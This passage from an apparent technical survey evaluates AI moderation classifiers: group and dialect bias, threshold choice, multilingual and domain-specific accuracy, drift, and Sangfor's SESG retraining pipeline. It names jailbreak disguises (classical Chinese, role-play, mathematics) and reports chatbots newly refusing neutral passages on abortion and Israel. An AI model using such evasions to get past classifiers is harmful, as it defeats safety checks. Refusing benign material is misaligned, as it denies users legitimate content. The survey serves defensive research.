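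*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) found related differences in three open guard models. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For Qwen3Guard, the figures were 68.3% and 43.6%. Both models also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. These rates are high because the study used web sentences that at least one cruder filter had already flagged. The sentences themselves may also explain some of the difference, since mentions of one group may come from sexual advertisements more often. In a smaller sample, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the guards flagged, but they were deciding whether text should stay in training data, not whether a chatbot should answer it.

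Dialect bias in moderation classifiers was known before chatbot logs existed. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports that classifiers trained on tweets flagged Black-aligned English as abusive more often than white-aligned English in almost every case. *Not Safe for All* (2026) compared five English dialects in prompts for image generators. One text filter's rate of blocking harmless prompts was 28 percentage points higher for Chicano English than for standard American English. Another safety method showed little such effect, so the problem is not inevitable.

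Reclaimed slurs are harder still, because the same word can be an insult or an expression of solidarity. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight models and Perspective API on 300 social-media posts labelled by members of the communities concerned. WildGuard flagged every post in which the annotators considered the slur reclaimed. However, it was built for chatbot prompts, and the annotators had been told to assume that the writer belonged to the group, information the model did not have. Agreement with the annotators still varied between slurs, and was lowest for the one reclaimed in Black communities, where it was at or below chance for nearly every system.

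Changing the policy helped only partly. When Chance and Chang revised ShieldGemma's policy text to allow reclaimed language, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the lower scores also made the model more likely to miss real abuse.

Groups that suffer more false alarms may also get less protection. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) reports that guard models detect overt hate well but often miss stereotypes about groups. Llama Guard 3's F1 ranged from 0 to 90 across the datasets. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, two of whom work for the moderation vendor Tuteliq, attribute both false alarms and missed abuse to classifiers that react to wording instead of what a message does. If so, raising the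 threshold to reduce false alarms for speakers of a dialect would also leave them more exposed to abuse. Sabadin and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both errors for each group, since a classifier that flags almost nothing would look fair if researchers counted only false alarms.

Evidence about sex education and fiction is less direct. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier research showing that filtering with lists of banned sexual words removes material by sex educators. The guards they tested agreed moderately with one such list (kappa was about 0.25 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.50 for the other two), so they may make some of the same mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study in which OpenAI's filter flagged a substantial portion of 3,309 GPT-written synopses of popular American television shows.

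Whether a classifier should flag a plea for help about self-harm depends largely on how the policy defines the category. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for its own tests prohibits encouraging self-harm or giving instructions for it, so a plea for help is allowed. One of NVIDIA's templates lists only "Suicide and Self Harm", and a classifier could reasonably flag the same plea under that heading. The operator's response then matters more than the flag. Showing the user a crisis line could help, but ending the conversation could leave a person in distress with nobody to talk to.

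### The case for strict and for permissive settings

Artificial Analysis recommends permissive settings for consumer chat and creative tools, where frequent refusals frustrate users and a few misses are tolerable. When harmful messages are rare, a permissive setting also spares reviewers from having to check flagged messages that are almost all harmless. The classifier is rarely the only protection, since the chatbot may refuse a harmful request that the classifier passes.

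The argument for strict settings is that some misses are far worse than many refusals. Artificial Analysis cites clinical tools and child safety as uses where a single miss can be unacceptable. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the formula above gives a threshold of about 0.001, and the operator should accept very low precision.

Strictness is less effective against someone who keeps trying. If each jailbreak attempt has a 2.4% chance of success, as with WildGuard in the filter experiment, and attempts are independent, someone who makes 30 attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. Halving the success rate per attempt would still leave a 30% chance. An operator worried about determined attackers therefore also needs to notice repeated attempts from one account, which a classifier that reads one message at a time can't do.

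An operator can set different thresholds for different kinds of content, such as a low one for weapons and a high one for profanity, or for different actions. If a flag only triggers a second automatic check, a false alarm might be a hundredth as harmful as a miss, which justifies a threshold of about 0.01. If a flag closes the user's account, a false alarm might be as harmful as a miss, and the threshold should be 0.5.

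## Performance in other languages and on other topics

Most of the evidence comes from English. ToxicChat is over 99% English, LMSYS-Chat-1M about 78%, and WildChat about 53%, counted by turn. ToxicChat's test half has 5,083 messages, so at most about 50 are in other languages, and at the dataset's usual rate of toxicity only three or four of those would be toxic. A classifier's ToxicChat score therefore doesn't measure how well it handles other languages, such as Hindi.

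The larger logs cover more languages, but they contain few flagged conversations in the less common ones. A language that makes up 0.1% of LMSYS-Chat-1M has about 1,000 conversations. At the log's overall rates, OpenAI's moderation service would have flagged about 54 of them, including 34 for sexual content and perhaps one for self-harm.

### Where the errors come from

Fine-tuning teaches a model the policy, but the model learns the language mostly in earlier training. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that even models that translated well were near chance at judging whether a sentence was grammatical, and that they accepted incorrect sentences more often than they rejected correct ones. Grammar is a different task from moderation, but a classifier with the same tendency would let too many harmful messages through. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a shortcut with the opposite effect, in which non-Latin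 script alone raises a message's unsafe score. A classifier that relied on it would wrongly block too many messages in Arabic or Thai.

Developers usually make up for missing data by translating English examples. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, assembled 1.91 million training items in 17 languages. About 1.47 million are machine translations of WildGuard's data, and 430,000 are real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish, points out this heavy reliance on translation. A dataset translated from English is unlikely to contain a slur that exists only in Polish. The most common violations in PolyGuard's translated data were also different from those in its logged conversations, with non-violent crimes and hate in the former and sex crimes and sexual content in the latter.

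In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) tried to make translated data less foreign. A language model picked out English items tied to a particular culture and rewrote them for another, so that a request for a joke about Jews might become one about Sikhs in the Indian version. The researchers then translated the items with Google Translate. To catch errors, they translated each item back into English and kept it only if an English classifier gave it the same label as before. Cultural adaptation raised the average F1 over eight test sets from 81.7 to 82.8. The gain may be small because the rewriting happens in English, so it changes names and customs but adds no local wording.

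Teacher labels can also get worse outside English. Kumar and colleagues labelled the English items with several models and copied those labels to the translations. They labelled the logged conversations with GPT-4o alone because Llama Guard 3 performed poorly on other languages, so no second model checked those labels. Human annotators then reviewed 50 items per language. Their agreement on what was harmful was only 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa. Their majority labels for the English originals and the translations agreed much better, at 0.94, although the annotators judged both versions of each item and may have aimed for consistency. Translation seems to have preserved the labels, but deciding what they should be was harder.

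The last source of error is a threshold chosen on English data. Qwen3Guard counts its "controversial" verdicts as violations in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores by language on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic and harmless prompts.

| Classifier | English | Spanish | Japanese | Indonesian | Arabic | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
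| WildGuard | 93.9 | 80.3 | 53.1 | 41.5 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 95.4 | 78.1 | 53.4 | 34.9 | 21.1 | 35.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 48.3 | 49.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
| PolyGuard, Qwen version | 91.2 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 74.6 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 88.9 | 91.3 | 75.3 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8 | 77.4 | 53.9 | 54.9 | 43.5 | 43.9 |

Switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode lowers its F1 score by 17 points in English and by 45 in Arabic, where it falls to 43.5. If every remaining flag were correct, loose mode would catch about 28% of the toxic Arabic prompts, compared with 60% of the English ones. An operator could easily make the mistake of using loose mode for Arabic. Loose mode scores 82.8 on ToxicChat and strict mode scores 68.9, so anyone who tuned the classifier on English chat logs would choose loose mode.

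### What multilingual training buys

The table shows that classifiers trained mostly on English data can score much lower in other languages. WildGuard and NVIDIA's older Nemotron guard have the two highest scores in English but score below 22 in Arabic. PolyGuard, trained on logs and translations of WildGuard's data, scores 84.9 in Arabic.

Qwen3Guard's training data contains 1.19 million items, of which about 27% are in Chinese, 22% in English and 5% in Arabic. Languages outside the 13 largest together make up 5.6%. The model nominally supports 119 languages, and its average of 83.9 on the less common ones suggests that much of its ability carries over from the underlying Qwen3 model. It could still perform very poorly in some of them.

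NVIDIA's newer guards have the same reporting problem. Joshi and colleagues report that the third version of Nemotron Safety Guard improved on the second by a relative 31%, which raises the average F1 on multilingual tests from 64.2 to about 84.2, about one point above PolyGuard. For the smaller Nemotron 3 Content Safety, NVIDIA publishes only averages, including an F1 of 0.90 on RTP-LX and 0.80 on PolyGuard's test prompts. LabIndex's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*, a third-party summary, lists an average accuracy of 96.5% for that model across 12 languages, but a classifier with 98.9% accuracy in eleven languages and 70% in the twelfth would have the same average.

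PolyGuard also directly tests what logged conversations add in a multilingual setting. Kumar and colleagues trained the same model on translations, on logs, and on both.

| Training data | PolyGuard's own test (F1) | Other multilingual tests (F1) | Toxic and unsafe sets (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| Logs only | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3 |

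On the outside tests, training on the logs worked as well as training on over three times as many translated items. The logs appeared not to help only on PolyGuard's own test, which consists of translations from WildGuard's test set. The WildGuard ablation showed the same pattern in English. A second model, based on Ministral, gave similar results, but the smallest of the three models did better when trained on translations than on logs. The recall column includes ToxicChat, which comes from the same website as some of the logs, and recall doesn't count false alarms.

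Some published comparisons are too inconsistent to rank classifiers. On the multilingual part of XSafety, a set of questions in ten languages, Kumar and colleagues give PolyGuard an F1 of 35 or 37, depending on the labelling policy, while Joshi and colleagues give it 64.5. This gap is far larger than those between most of the classifiers. XSafety was designed to test chatbots, and Kumar and colleagues had to add moderation labels themselves, so differences in labelling or in the choice of items could explain the gap.

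### OpenAI's models outside English

Kumar and colleagues tested OpenAI's omni-moderation on English and multilingual versions of four benchmarks. The scores are F1.

| Test | Omni-moderation, English | Omni-moderation, multilingual | PolyGuard, English | PolyGuard, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 87.5 | 74.1 | 91.3 | 83.2 |
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | 74.4 | 68.1 | 74.4 | 69.5 |
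| MultiJail | 82.6 | 66.9 | 93.9 | 86.4 |
| XSafety | 58.0 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 35.3 |

Omni-moderation and PolyGuard perform equally well on OpenAI's own test set in English, and PolyGuard is slightly ahead when that set is translated. Omni-moderation's score falls more than PolyGuard's outside English on three of the four tests. A developer who uses omni-moderation to label a multilingual log should therefore expect the examples labeled "harmless" to include more missed violations in other languages than in English.

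Tests on single-language datasets are harder to interpret. Omni-moderation caught 99.8% of toxic items in a Portuguese set but only 54.2% in a similar English one. It is unlikely to understand Portuguese better than English, so the datasets probably differ in how blatant their toxic items are or in what their annotators counted as toxic. Such differences, rather than language, may also explain why it caught only 41.6% of toxic items in a Ukrainian set and 34.0% in a set of Thai tweets.

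People also mix languages within one message. On 315 attack prompts that combine several languages, omni-moderation's F1 was 74.2, compared with 82.8 on the English versions. PolyGuard's F1 fell from 94.1 to 88.6, and that of MD-Judge, an English-centred classifier, fell from 91.2 to 50.0. In a second test, most classifiers did worse on mixed messages than on English ones but better than on full translations, presumably because some of the words that signal harm were still in English.

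OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages with a translated multiple-choice exam in general knowledge. OpenAI says the exam does not directly assess classification against a policy. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 85.3% in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. It will probably also moderate less accurately in Yoruba than in Spanish, but the exam can't show whether it would mostly miss violations or block harmless messages.

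In an independent test, *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran several classifiers on six existing multilingual benchmarks. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model averaged an F1 of 0.71, compared with 0.57 for omni-moderation, 0.76 for the third Nemotron Safety Guard and 0.77 for PolyGuard. Most of the languages in these benchmarks are widely spoken. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, warns that high English scores, such as 97.3 for the same gpt-oss-safeguard model, do not carry over to low-resource languages.

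### Misses and false alarms by language

Few multilingual papers report both kinds of error for each language. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) comes closest. It reports results for a 0.8-billion-parameter classifier on PolyGuard's test set, which repeats the same 1,709 exchanges in 17 languages. Across all languages, the classifier wrongly flagged 1,482 harmless replies and missed 360 harmful ones. About 16.6% of the replies are harmful, so the false-positive rate was about 6% and the miss rate about 7.5%.

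The classifier missed 4.6% of harmful replies in English and 22.2% in Hindi, or roughly 13 and 63 of the approximately 284 in each language. The 95% intervals are about 3–8% and 18–27%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Hindi accounts for about a sixth of all misses, which isn't visible in the overall rate. Miss rates on new messages may be higher, because the developers used the classifier's failures on this benchmark as seeds for new training data.

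Moderation models can also produce more false positives in low-resource languages. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports results for five small models used to check AI agents. Their recall was about a percentage point lower than in English at every resource level, but false positives rose clearly only in the two low-resource languages, Swahili and Amharic.

Guard models do not always perform best in English. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them on English and Chinese prompts in *TRACE*, and 17 had a higher F1 in Chinese. Even WildGuard scored 86.7 in Chinese and 86.3 in English. But the two sets contain different prompts, and they may also differ in their share of harmful prompts, which affects F1. A classifier with a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10% has an F1 of 87 if half the prompts are harmful and 90 if three-quarters are. Reporting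 false-positive and false-negative rates separately would remove the effect of that share.

### Finance, medicine and law

Specialised fields create a similar problem within English, since a harmful request may contain only technical vocabulary. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking how to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so the person is asking how to make risky assets look safer. A classifier that hasn't learned the term is unlikely to flag the request.

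The researchers built their training data in four steps:

1. Collect technical terms from Wikipedia, filter them with GPT-4o, and have people approve the rest. This left 989 terms for finance, 1,012 for medicine and 645 for law.
2. Have GPT-4o write harmful prompts around each term, and create harmless prompts from Wikipedia articles on the same subjects.
3. Have three models from different companies assign a harm category, and keep an item only if at least two choose the same one.
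4. Add general material, including 8,859 items from chat logs and other real-world sources and 27,887 from datasets written by people.

The test set has 2,275 items from the three fields. The table gives F1 for prompts in each field and for replies in all three combined.

| Classifier | Finance prompts | Medical prompts | Legal prompts | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
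| ShieldGemma 9B | 2.4 | 38.5 | 11.8 | 9.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 84.2 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive version | 84.8 | 77.7 | 85.7 | 87.2 |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 77.4 |
| ExpGuard | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 92.7 |

Choi and colleagues emphasise that ExpGuard beat WildGuard by 15.3 points on replies, but its lead over Aegis-Guard, the strongest general classifier on that task, was 5.5 points. Their ablation suggests that specialised training helped mainly with recognising harmful requests and contributed little on replies. Without any of the 19,907 specialised items, ExpGuard still scored 92.0 on replies, but its score on prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3, close to WildGuard's 84.4. Removing the logged data lowered the prompt score on this test by only 0.1, compared with 1.6 on public benchmarks.

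Even the eight-point gain on prompts may be partly an artefact, because the training and test items come from the same pipeline. The harmful and harmless prompts also come from different procedures, so a classifier could learn to tell them apart by style. Real questions from bank customers or patients would be a better test.

When the researchers disguised the specialised prompts as jailbreaks, some general classifiers, including Llama Guard 3, caught more of them. According to Choi and colleagues, these classifiers had probably missed the meaning of the original prompts and were now reacting to the visible signs of an attack.

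Experts checked only the finance labels. These experts were several of the researchers themselves, who had worked in banking, and they agreed closely with the models' labels (kappa was 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for replies). No doctors or lawyers checked the medical or legal labels. The whole dataset is in English, so it doesn't test how a classifier handles, for example, medical questions in Hindi.

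### Inability or disagreement

A classifier can score low because it misinterprets the text, or because it interprets the text correctly but applies a different policy. The operator needs better training data or another model to fix the first problem, but may only need a different rule to fix the second.

Comparing a classifier's scores across languages can help separate language failures from differences in policy. On RTP-LX, WildGuard scores 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. Its English score shows that it can apply something close to the test's policy, so its failure in Arabic is probably due to language. Llama Guard 3 scores 50.0 in English and 46.6 in Arabic, so the cause of its low scores affects both languages about equally. A plausible cause is that it uses a narrower definition of a violation than the test does.

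OpenAI's near-zero scores on the specialised test also look like disagreement about what counts as harmful. The service that Markov and colleagues described covers sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, while ExpGuard's 13 categories include fraud and unqualified professional advice. Some of ExpGuard's labels are debatable. One example labelled harmful is a request for advice on questioning potential jurors to exclude those with diverse viewpoints. Lawyers routinely try to select favourable jurors, so a reasonable policy might allow the request.

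Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, defined as deliberately spreading demonstrable falsehoods about governments, history or public figures. On its developer's internal set of such prompts in Chinese, Qwen3Guard's 8B model scores 88.6 in strict mode and WildGuard scores 17.8. WildGuard can process Chinese, since it scores 82.0 on a Chinese translation of WildGuardTest. Its policy also classes misinformation as harmful, so the two written definitions overlap. WildGuard may fail to identify false claims about Chinese history, or the test set's labels may go beyond Qwen3Guard's written definition. Outsiders can't tell which because they can't see the test set.

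Zhao, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark around national rules. They took 17 laws, draft laws and guidelines, used GPT-5 to extract rules from each in its original language, and generated test messages in that language without translating. The results below are for the simplest prompts, pooled over 13 language settings.

| Classifier | Received the rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
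| Omni-moderation | No | 1% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | No | 34% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | No | 44% | 6% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | No | 59% | 16% |
| PolyGuard, Qwen version | No | 67% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Yes | 94% | 27% |
| BabelGuard-7B | Yes | 99% | 6% |

Omni-moderation's recall of 1% is weak evidence of how well it handles different languages, because the rules include duties such as labelling AI-generated content and keeping human oversight of a system. There is no reason for a general content policy to forbid asking how to avoid such duties. BabelGuard, the researchers' own classifier, also had the advantage of being trained on the same rules.

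In a cleaner experiment, the researchers left a tenth of the rules out of BabelGuard's training. When they tested it on those rules without supplying the text, recall was 65% and the false-positive rate was 16%. Supplying the relevant rule raised recall to 77% and lowered the false-positive rate to 9%. The model and messages were the same, so the 12-point gain in recall came from the added information about the policy. The 23% of violations that the model still missed have some other cause.

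Some of those may be bad labels. Five language models supplied the labels, and the researchers kept an item only if at least four agreed. Individual native speakers matched these labels 88.1% of the time on the simplest prompts but only 72.6% on replies, where the text is deliberately close to the legal boundary. Agreement varied little between languages. Language models also wrote the messages, so "native text" is a loose description.

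The benchmark takes its Arabic rules from Saudi Arabia and its Portuguese rules from a bill in Brazil, so they may not suit users in Morocco or Portugal. An operator has to base its policy on where it offers the service, rather than on the language, and decide whether it is willing to enforce that government's rules at all. If it rejects a rule, a classifier that scores low on that rule is working as intended.

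### Checking a new language or field

Before collecting messages, the operator should write down which rules apply and ask native speakers to add local examples of both violations and harmless lookalikes. For a specialised field, practitioners should supply the examples. The harmless examples, such as a student asking how banks calculate a haircut on collateral, need to use the same vocabulary as the harmful ones. Otherwise, a classifier will score better on the test by flagging jargon.

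The annotators should judge the original message, not a translation. At least two should label each item so the operator can measure their agreement. If they disagree on a quarter of the items, the operator needs to revise the policy before attributing errors to the classifier.

The sample size depends mainly on the number of harmful items. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of the violations in a test.

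| Harmful items in the test | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|
| 20 | 64–95% |
| 100 | 77–91% |
| 200 | 79–89% |

The operator needs about 200 violating messages to estimate a classifier's miss rate to within five percentage points, which is enough to notice a problem as large as HaloGuard's in Hindi. With only 20, it can't distinguish a good classifier from one that misses a third of violations. It needs about 200 for each language or field, and for each harm category it wants to assess separately. If 3% of messages are violations, finding 200 by random sampling means reading about 6,700 messages in that language.

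Reading the flagged messages first saves work, but the operator must also read a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate recall. In an invented example, a classifier flags 300 of 10,000 Hindi messages, and reviewers confirm 200 as violations. They then read 1,000 of the 9,700 unflagged messages at random and find five more violations. This suggests the classifier missed about 49 in total, for a recall of 200 / 249, or 80%. Because five is a small count, the true number of misses could be anywhere from about 16 to 113, and recall anywhere from 64% to 93%. The operator can narrow this range by reading more unflagged messages. Sampling more heavily from those most likely to be violations, such as messages that scored just below the threshold or contain local slurs, also narrows it, but the operator must then weight the messages to correct for the uneven sampling.

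The false-positive rate is easier to estimate. In the same example, the classifier wrongly flagged 100 of roughly 9,750 harmless messages, or about 1%. The operator should compare both error rates with those for English messages sampled the same way. If only the miss rate is higher, lowering the threshold may be enough. If both rates are much higher, the classifier probably can't rank messages in that language well, which a new threshold won't fix.

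When a separate threshold helps, the operator should choose it on one set of labelled messages and test it on another. If a language has too little traffic for this, the operator can use the same threshold for it and related languages, although this may hide differences between them, or send more of its messages to human reviewers. The operator should test mixed-language messages separately, because software that picks a threshold by detecting the language may treat a mostly English message containing a Hindi threat as English.

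## Changes over time and retraining

A classifier does not change after training, but user requests, chatbot replies, and the moderation policy keep changing, as does the version of the proprietary system used to label training data or as a point of comparison. Retraining on recent messages fixes only some of the resulting errors.

### Users, chatbots and rules

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. The researchers combined about 3,900 jailbreak prompts with 19,650 harmless messages from WildChat, covering February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates, which the researchers sampled according to votes on a jailbreak-sharing website. The timeline is therefore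 partly simulated, and drift in real traffic could be faster or slower.

In WildChat, the chatbot's replies were toxic more often than users' messages in April and May 2023. After June, users' messages were toxic more often, and the toxic share of replies kept falling. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to OpenAI's model update of June 27. But they also suspended their GPT-4 service from July to October to save money, so the mix of models changed at almost the same time.

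As a chatbot's replies become safer, violations become rarer and the reply classifier's precision falls, which can make the classifier look worse. The operator may then only need to raise the threshold. The classifier needs retraining if the remaining harmful replies are also of a different kind, such as dangerous advice in neutral language instead of explicit stories.

New requests change p(x), how often each kind of message x occurs, but a new policy rule changes p(y | x), the correct label y for a given message. If an operator bans gambling tips, every tip in the old training set is now wrongly labelled harmless, and adding recent messages won't correct those labels. Someone has to find the affected examples and relabel them. The automatic retraining that Piet and colleagues propose, described below, assumes that a message's correct label never changes, so it can't handle a new rule.

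### Moderation services between versions

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used Perspective API to rescore about 100,000 prompts taken from web text. The API had rated 21,744 of them toxic by September 2020, but only 11,676 in February 2023. This is a 46% drop, although the researchers report 49%. Only 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic. A classifier that reproduced the 2020 labels perfectly would therefore have a precision of about 53% against the 2023 labels.

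The new scores also changed a public ranking of 37 language models. Rescoring the same stored text moved one OpenAI model from 35th to 23rd place for toxicity. *Get more for less* (2024) also found large differences from the original scores in September 2023.

OpenAI announced the switch to omni-moderation in September 2024. It reported a 42% improvement on an internal test of 40 languages, including a 6.4-fold improvement in Telugu, and added two categories for advice on wrongdoing. A developer who labelled half a log before the switch and half afterwards would probably find more violations in the second half, even if users behaved the same way.

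*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for detecting unannounced changes in moderation. Every two weeks, it sends Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues to OpenAI's moderation service and asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat them. GPT-4.1 refused substantially more Israel-related passages in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing passages on medication abortion in early September. The researchers suggest political events as possible reasons but don't establish a cause. Although these changes were in chatbot refusals rather than the moderation service's flags, a developer using one of these chatbot models to label training data could suddenly lose labels on those topics.

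Vendors also retire the proprietary systems that researchers use for comparison. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 27, 2025 as the shutdown date for the text-moderation models, including the "latest" version that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023. The January 2024 version of GPT-4, which Rao and colleagues compared with WildGuard, had a shutdown date of March 26, 2026. Outside researchers can no longer repeat either comparison with the original systems.

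Developers can reduce the problem by using a dated version, such as omni-moderation-2024-09-26, which OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* lists as available. That keeps labels comparable until OpenAI retires the version. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. After Perspective closes, researchers can still compare new classifiers with it on those texts, but they can't get its scores for new messages.

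### How Sangfor finds new failures

Sangfor Technologies, a Shenzhen company, sells a moderation classifier to businesses. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), the system that has handled most of the classifier's updates since April 2026. The classifier has 1.7 billion parameters and was originally trained on about 200,000 Chinese and English records. The company's security team produced most of these, and some came from public datasets, including ToxicChat.

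SESG deals with two kinds of failure. In the first, users disguise a familiar request in a new form, for example by rewriting it in classical Chinese. The security team learns of these jailbreaks from customer feedback, red-team exercises (in which staff attack their own system), recent papers and security forums. In the second, the wording is ordinary but the classifier was never trained on that kind of harm. Customers report most of these failures, for example when a bank notices that requests for gambling help are getting through.

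SESG also searches for new kinds of harm automatically. It converts each conversation x into a list of numbers, called an embedding and written φ(x), so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. It then calculates the average distance from x to the ten most similar training examples x′:

s(x) = (1/10) × Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

A high score means that a conversation is unlike anything in the training data. To set a threshold, SESG scores each training example against the rest, then keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of those examples. Even if traffic looked exactly like the training data, SESG would keep about 1% of it, or 10,000 conversations in a million. It therefore groups similar conversations and alerts the security team only when a group reaches 30. The team decides whether the group is a new harm, a harmless change in use or noise. Ming and colleagues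 don't report how many of the new threats this search found before a customer did.

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the process. Its classifier, built on the small language model GPT-2, measures how far each prompt is from the centres of the safe and unsafe training examples. If even the nearer centre is too far away, the system updates a small part of the model. In its developers' own tests, it recognised 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks as unfamiliar, needed a median of two update steps to adapt to an attack, and kept an F1 of about 85 on familiar prompts. But every unfamiliar input in those tests was a jailbreak, so the results don't show whether the method detects new harms in ordinary wording.

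### From 30 examples to a new version

Once the security team has confirmed a failure, it describes the failure and supplies at least 30 examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, and usually half in Chinese and half in English.

For a new jailbreak, the models work out rewriting rules from the examples and apply them to both harmful and harmless plain requests, so that the classifier doesn't learn to flag classical Chinese itself. For a new category of harm, they write harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subject. For gambling, one harmful request asks which betting system is more scientific for a dice game, and its harmless counterpart asks how banks can detect illegal flows of money. A model then checks the labels against rules drawn from the security team's description.

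SESG next selects examples according to the deployed classifier's mistakes. It runs the classifier eight times on each example and counts the example as hard if any verdict is wrong or the average confidence is 0.8 or lower. It keeps all the hard examples. It also keeps some easy ones, equal to 50% of the number of hard examples for the label the classifier handles better and 25% for the label it handles worse. The published totals for two rounds imply these counts:

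| Round | Label | Hard examples | Easy examples kept | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Harmful | 1,520 | 380 | 1,900 |
| Gambling | Harmless | 560 | 280 | 840 |
| Role-play | Harmful | 570 | 285 | 855 |
| Role-play | Harmless | 1,104 | 276 | 1,380 |

The selected set still favours the label on which the classifier made more errors, but less strongly than the hard examples alone would. Using only the hard examples lowered F1 by about nine points in both rounds. The selected set gave similar F1 to all 4,000 examples, with 98.6 against 97.3 for gambling and 98.4 against 98.5 for role-play. The main benefit of selection is a smaller training set, which matters because SESG retrains from the base model each round on everything it has kept so far.

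The new version's F1 determines what happens next:

- If F1 on the new threat is below 90, SESG generates new data.
- If it is at least 95 and F1 has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier threat, the new version is ready to deploy.
- Otherwise, SESG runs a round of reinforcement learning that penalises misses more than false alarms, then tests the model again.
- After a second failure, people take over.

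The five-point limit applies to each round separately, so a classifier could lose four points on an old threat in every round and still pass. This didn't happen in the six published rounds. The rule also sets no limit on false alarms in ordinary traffic.

### What six rounds achieved

Sangfor faced 15 new threats between April and June 2026, and SESG closed 14 of them. Ming and colleagues studied six in detail. Four rounds took about 16 hours each, and the two that needed reinforcement learning took about 24, compared with 40 to 90 hours per threat by hand. People spent about two hours on each round. The 16 hours cover preparing the evidence, generating and checking data, and training, but not noticing the threat or reviewing the release.

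The table gives F1 on the researchers' test sets. The "best rival" is whichever of eight open classifiers scored highest on that threat.

| Threat | Harmful / harmless test items | Before | After six rounds | Best rival | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 1,039 / 898 | 72.7 | 96.2 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| False territorial claims | 2,034 / 1,795 | 21.6 | 99.1 | 27.1 | 18.8 |
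| Dangerous safety advice | 128 / 56 | 61.0 | 99.2 | 88.8 | 70.1 |
| Gambling | 357 / 399 | 52.4 | 98.2 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| Role-play | 1,260 / 643 | 84.1 | 97.9 | 86.6 | 94.5 |
| Requests written as mathematics | 413 / 497 | 58.0 | 97.0 | 78.4 | 92.5 |

The original classifier caught only 42.6% of harmful gambling requests. On role-play, it caught 97.4% of harmful prompts but also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. The shift between training data and traffic thus caused both under-blocking and over-blocking. The over-blocking is hard to see from the role-play F1 of 84.1, because flagging every prompt in that test would score about 80. After separate rounds of retraining for gambling and role-play, the classifier caught 98.9% of the harmful gambling requests and 97.7% of the harmful role-play prompts, with false-positive rates below 2% on both tests.

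Some of this may not be drift. Ming and colleagues call role-play one of the oldest jailbreak techniques, so the classifier may already have handled role-play badly when Sangfor deployed it.

AdaptiveGuard's detector flagged none of the false territorial claims or dangerous safety advice, because their wording did not look unusual. For the other four threats, it flagged 20–60% of the examples as unfamiliar. The researchers gave AdaptiveGuard SESG's full set of generated examples anyway, but it still scored lower than SESG on all six threats. However, people confirmed each threat for SESG, while AdaptiveGuard had to detect the threats itself, and its developers had designed it for jailbreaks.

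### How far to trust the results

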